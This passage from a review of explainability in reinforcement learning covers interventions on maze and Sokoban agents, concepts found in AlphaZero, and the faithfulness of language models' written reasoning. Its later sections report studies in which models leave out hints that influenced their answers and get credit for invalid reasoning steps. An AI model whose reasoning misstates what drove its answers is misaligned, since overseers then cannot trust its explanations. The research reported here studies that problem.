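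The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers (32,768 in total). In 11 of the channels, the location of the high values moved with the cheese's position in the maze. To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from a different maze and looked at the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes separate.

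| Cheese in the other maze | Mazes in which the most likely move changed |
|---|---|
| In a different place | 40% |
| In the same place | 11% |

These channels therefore mainly contributed the location of the cheese, although the 11 per cent shows that they carried other information too. The 40 per cent is harder to judge, because moving the cheese doesn't always change which way the agent should turn.

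In a more direct test, Mini and colleagues set a single number in one channel to 5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the matching square in the maze. They measured the effect by the average probability, per step, of following the direct path to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11. If those probabilities were the same at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour about 1.3 per cent of the time with one channel altered and 2.6 per cent with all 11.

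Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either change, so the network must also process the cheese's location in ways the researchers didn't find. They also calculated the difference between the layer's values with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, which is hard to explain as a simple desire for cheese.

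These experiments explain part of the agent's objective. Rachum and colleagues counted only three papers that target an agent's objective. The experiments are stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted where the agent would go and then made it go there. But they don't fully explain why the agent prefers the corner in one maze and the cheese in another.

### Looking for a plan

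Knowing an agent's goal doesn't reveal whether the agent plans how to reach it. Sokoban is a good game for studying planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid and can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with a memory and three internal rounds of computation before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning that, unlike AlphaZero, it was not given a model of the game to search through. They counted the agent as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their consequences, and acted on the result.

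They began with probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it runs. Here the fact was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, with "never" as a fifth possible answer. The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and the probe gives every answer k a score:

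score(k) = w(k) · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers, w(k) is a list of weights that the probe learns for answer k, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. With five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. Similar probes given the puzzle instead of the activations did far worse, so the network must have computed most of the answer.

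When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also kept the agent still for its first five steps. Over those steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and watched what the agent did. Adding w(k) to a square's activations makes the network represent answer k more strongly there:

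g′ = g + w(k)

They built levels that the agent could solve by a short or a long route, and would normally solve by the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The test succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
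|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it, but the probe vectors did better in every layer. The main weakness is that the 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs that the researchers had made for the study.

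Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels with another network of the same design. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also used a more careful intervention, which makes the smallest change that raises a score to a chosen level α:

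h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probe's weights, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose h is (2, 0), p is (1, 2) and the target score α is 12. The score h · p is 2, so it has to rise by 10. Since ‖p‖² is 5, the method adds 10/5 = 2 times p to h, which gives (4, 4) and a score of 12. Adding p only once would have raised the score to 7.

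Changing a box's planned direction altered its movement as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Some attempts failed because the agent resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 20.7 per cent of cases, even by the same lenient measure, although the probe for that direction predicted well. The network therefore seems to follow a plan for the boxes' routes, and the agent's own path seems to be largely a consequence of that plan.

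The plan also explains why the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these cycles than at other times. They concluded that the agent was gaining time to compute before making a move it couldn't undo. Giving it six extra steps to compute at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent.

### How the network builds its plan

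Four of these researchers later found a simpler description. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory, 32 in each of three layers. They identified 59 "path channels", which show where a box or the agent will move and in which direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right, so people can read the plan without training a probe.

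To test these labels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the values for box movement also redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the earlier probe did.

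The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels and found that these weights extend a path one square at a time from both ends. Suppose a box in column 1 has to move right to a target in column 5, which takes a push from each of columns 1 to 4. The network first marks column 1, where the box is, and column 4, next to the target. The forward connections then mark column 2 and the backward ones column 3, which completes the path. If there is an obstacle, the network puts a negative value there, and the same connections carry that value back along the path and erase the last few steps. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

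This account also led to a successful prediction. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its paths tended to fade on larger ones. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

The network usually chooses the shorter of two paths because that path's two ends meet first. The researchers could use this to make the agent choose the longer path. Longer paths do not have lower values in the path channels, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for each step. An explanation that the network compared the penalties would therefore predict the right move but misdescribe how the network chose it.

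It is less clear whether this process counts as search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network generates several plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the best, though it reports this with low confidence. The 2025 study describes a search from both ends in which partial paths compete, and concludes that the network optimises a goal of its own. The studies disagree partly about how much comparison a process needs to count as search.

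The plan in one position is a local explanation, even though it covers many future moves. The account of the weights is global because the same weights process every puzzle. Both explanations are post-hoc. The account of the weights is incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one network in detail and checked the main findings on four others. This kind of network suits such analysis unusually well because each square of the puzzle has its own place in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

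### Chess ideas without names

A probe can only find concepts the researcher has thought of in advance. This is a serious limitation with AlphaZero, whose best concepts may be ones no chess player has thought of. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which means that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector v, a direction in the network's activations, and look for

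min ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Making this sum small tends to set most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Some concepts apply to a single position, but the researchers mainly wanted ones that motivate a sequence of moves. They therefore used AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

Two filters then removed most of the unsuitable concepts. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and another program had to be able to learn and use it. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

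Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding the program's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero encodes some knowledge that people don't have but can learn.

This is unusual evidence for an explanation, because the people who used it could play better as a result. However, the group had only four people, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The concepts also have no names, so a grandmaster who describes one in words may be describing something slightly different from the vector. A method that looks for single directions will also miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated form.

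The explanation is post-hoc, but its scope is again between local and global, since one concept can apply to many positions without describing the whole policy.

### Reasoning without labels

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for game agents, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

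The reasoning therefore has no labels. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, all 1,000 actions share one reward. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct and earns the full reward, even though the step is invalid. Training then makes that step more likely, just as it made the CoinRun agent more likely to run to the right.

With language models, the lack of labels affects the explanation as well as the decision, because the model learned to produce the reasoning that people read to find out why it gave its answer.

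A teacher could mark every step, but the marks would show whether the steps are valid, not whether they describe what the network did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines faithfulness, which is the same idea as fidelity, as how far the written steps match the computation that produced the answer. The survey notes that reward models, which are networks that score a model's output during training, give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations because they have no access to what caused the answer. Outcome-based training avoids this pressure toward plausible but unfaithful explanations, but it doesn't reward faithfulness either.

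### Is written reasoning intrinsic or post-hoc?

Written reasoning is a local explanation because it concerns one answer to one question. Its timing is harder to classify. The model writes the reasoning before the answer and can read it while producing that answer. In that respect, the reasoning resembles an intrinsic explanation, like the instructions in the Minecraft agent's log, more than a separate analysis of a finished decision.

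But the Minecraft agent's higher level could use its old skills only through those instructions, whereas a language model's answer can draw on more than its written reasoning. It can also draw directly on the question and on calculations inside the network that never appear in the text. The model may have settled on an answer before writing its reasoning, which would make the reasoning a post-hoc justification even though it appears before the answer.

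The label therefore depends on how the model produced the answer, and it can differ from one question to the next. A step is part of the decision process if changing its content would change the answer; otherwise it is at best a commentary. Even when a step is part of the process, people can read only its text, not the workings of the network that produced it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

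Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels similarly gave the researchers a cause they already knew about.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often language models mention a hint that affected their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these faithfulness rates were as low as 25 per cent for Claude and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Further outcome-based reinforcement learning improved the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

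Reinforcement learning may have made written reasoning more faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on multiple-choice questions that contained a cue. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the corresponding model without reasoning training. In an additional experiment, reward models appeared to make responses less faithful, which could partly explain the gap.

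No single percentage can describe how faithful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in one test and 59 per cent in another, and its results varied even more within a third. *Lie to Me* describes this third test, an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Perhaps the model comments on harmful hints because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning, whereas helpful hints confirm it.

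These tests also cover only one kind of cause, the planted hint. A model that mentions the hint may leave out other influences, and Chua and Evans say their result might not hold in broader tests. The 2026 survey concludes that no current method reliably improves faithfulness when faithfulness is measured more comprehensively.

### Rewarding faithfulness directly

*Why2Speak* (August 2026) tested an obvious remedy, which is to reward models for reasoning that their decisions depend on. It used models that can choose not to act. Adding this reward brought no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy alone, or over the model before this training, even in the quantity the reward was meant to increase.

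According to the paper, the reward probably measured the wrong kind of dependence, because a model can earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning without depending on what the reasoning says. Suppose that scrambling a model's reasoning changes its decision in 40 cases out of 100, but replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler changes it in 35. Most of the effect then comes from disrupting the usual format, and little from the content. Saliency tests have a similar problem, because their results can reflect how the researcher hid the pixels more than which pixels mattered.

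*Why2Speak* also found that three training runs with the same reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did. Researchers who train only one model with each reward could therefore easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the reward.

Written reasoning may also cover less of what models do than it used to. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning it does write out could be entirely accurate and still omit most of the steps it used to solve a problem.

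### How much of a large network can anyone explain?

The alternative is to study the network directly, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to do this completely, by breaking language models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its focus over the past year, mainly to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growth in unwritten reasoning and unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems that needs explaining. In part of the new work, the team investigates such incidents by asking what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its situation led to a decision. This is a move from global explanations towards local ones.

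Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata found that some ordinary improvements to the design made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

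Even a correct description of what each neuron responds to only begins to explain how the neurons work together. Researchers labelled 75 of the 96 channels in the Sokoban network, which has about 1.3 million weights, yet they describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. The doubts about individual neurons also arose from an image classifier trained on labelled pictures, so this part of the difficulty can't be due to reinforcement learning.
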